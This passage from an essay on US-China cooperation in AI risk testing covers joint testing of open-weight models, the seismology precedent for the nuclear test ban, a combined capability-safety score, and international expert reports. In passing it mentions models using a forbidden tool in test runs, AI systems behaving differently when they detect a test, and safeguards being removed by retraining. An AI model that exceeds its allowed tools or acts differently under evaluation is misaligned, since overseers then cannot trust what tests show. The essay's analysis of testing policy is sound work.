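Access to the models is another obstacle. Song and colleagues describe an ideal arrangement in which outside testers could not see a model's parameters and its developer could not see the exact tests. That could suit rivals, but neither side has offered it for its best models. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a July commentary for the Brookings Institution (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), reports that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access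 to Claude Mythos and that the US government restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users.

Open-weight models avoid this obstacle, because testers in both countries can download the same one. They could first check whether they get the same result. Suppose American testers see a model use a forbidden tool in 30 of 100 independent runs, and Chinese testers see it do so in 45 of 100. If the tests were equivalent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so the testers would have good reason to compare their prompts, tools and marking. Neither government would have to reveal a secret model, though they would learn nothing directly about the models that worry them most.

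MacCarthy and Schonander favour a modest exchange of this sort, in which specialists would meet regularly to share methods for testing and reducing a short list of risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI errors that damage critical infrastructure. Each country would adopt only the practices it found useful, without negotiation. The agenda would exclude chip controls and pressure on China to restrict its open-weight models.

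They also want both countries to send the right people. At a 2024 meeting in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards politics and trade.

Some proposals go further. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants talks to produce some limits on both countries' AI. They also cite the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks the two governments could define red lines in areas such as cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both proposals went too far for the next phase. Since then, according to Bessent in AsiaOne, Trump and Xi have agreed on one red line, that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. That agreement resembles the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which MacCarthy and Schonander suggest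 as a model because each country had its own reasons for the policy. But an exchange that never led to more binding commitments could become a substitute for them.

### Two decades of shared earthquakes

Seismologists from rival countries worked together for about 20 years before governments agreed on a complete nuclear test ban. The United Nations' disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts in 1976 to study how countries could jointly detect and identify seismic events, according to *GSETT 3*, a paper on the group's third large test. By the time of the second test, the group included experts from the United States, the Soviet Union and China, according to a report to the Conference on Disarmament.

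The group increased the amount of data exchanged in stages. In its first test, in 1984, countries exchanged mainly summary measurements of each tremor over a network built for weather data, according to Console's *The GSE Story*. An earlier report by the group to the Conference on Disarmament says its practical tests had produced previously unavailable technical information. In 1987 the experts agreed to a second test, in which they would also exchange waveforms, the detailed recordings of how the ground moved. According to Ringdal (1996), the third test began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995, by which time the group had developed and tested the basic principles of an international monitoring system.

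Diplomats then negotiated a test ban under instructions, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, to take the group's work into account. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. The dispute over three or seven inspections had helped to prevent a complete ban in 1963, so a shared method of detection was progress. Political obstacles remained, though, and the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. It has never entered into force.

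AI testers could copy the gradual approach by exchanging scores first and full transcripts of test runs later. But Daley considers the group an imperfect model, because it took two decades and belonged to an established system of arms control. An AI version would need short cycles and frequent revision, and could start with unofficial exercises or separate national ones. AI would also be harder to study than earthquakes, which changed little between 1976 and 1995. AI systems change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test.

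### One score for capability and safety?

Joint testers might be tempted to combine capability and safety into a single number. A simple version would be

combined score = capability × (1 − safety)

where capability is the share of dangerous tasks a model can do and safety is the share of harmful requests it refuses. Suppose Model A can do 80% of the tasks and refuses 90% of the requests, while Model B can do 40% and refuses 80%. Both score 0.08, so they look equally dangerous.

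If both models are open-weight and someone retrains them to refuse nothing, A's score rises to 0.8 and B's to 0.4. The original tie depended on safeguards that any skilled user could remove. It also depended on multiplying capability by the share of requests that get through. If the testers averaged the two instead, A would score 0.45 and B 0.30 even before retraining.

A combined score is still better than a capability score alone, because it would fall when a developer improved the safeguards. But it isn't a probability, and it leaves out how many people will try to misuse the model and how much damage they would do. Rival governments would also have an incentive to argue for whichever formula favoured their own companies. China would probably object to a formula that treated every open model's safeguards as worthless, because its leading models are mostly open-weight. The two countries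 would find it easier to publish the capability and safety scores separately.

### What scientists can agree on

Chinese and American experts have contributed to the same scientific reports without committing their governments to anything. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University among its senior advisers, along with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton. The report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any contributor or supporting government. Contributors to *The Singapore Consensus* also came from both countries and took part as individuals.

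Governments were less united than the scientists. China nominated an expert to the 2026 report's advisory panel. The United States isn't on the list of nominating countries, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, confirmed that it had declined to back the report.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI capabilities improve quickly while evidence about the risks emerges slowly. Governments may adopt measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. Even for crimes that already happen, such as scams and blackmail that use AI-generated content, the report finds many documented cases but little systematic data on frequency and severity, the two things a danger metric needs.

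The experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Song and colleagues quote the 2025 edition of the report, which found that some experts considered it implausible within the next several years and others considered it likely. A third group thought it only modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. Rival governments could accept this as a fair description of expert opinion without choosing a side, which would at least make it harder for either to present its own view as settled science.

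The United Nations has a similar project. Its panel of 40 experts, who come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, is meant to record where scientists agree and disagree, and it leaves policy to governments. The panel published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* in July 2026. In announcing the report, the United Nations said that governments were making major decisions about AI with rapidly changing and often conflicting evidence. According to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai, the report has a section on gaps in the evidence.

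The panel's co-chairs, including Bengio, described the report as a common baseline for all governments, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. Their next report will inform a meeting in New York in May 2027. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of software task that AI can complete grows about tenfold in a year. An annual review's capability figures will therefore be badly out of date before the next review appears, though its list of missing evidence will probably stay current for longer.
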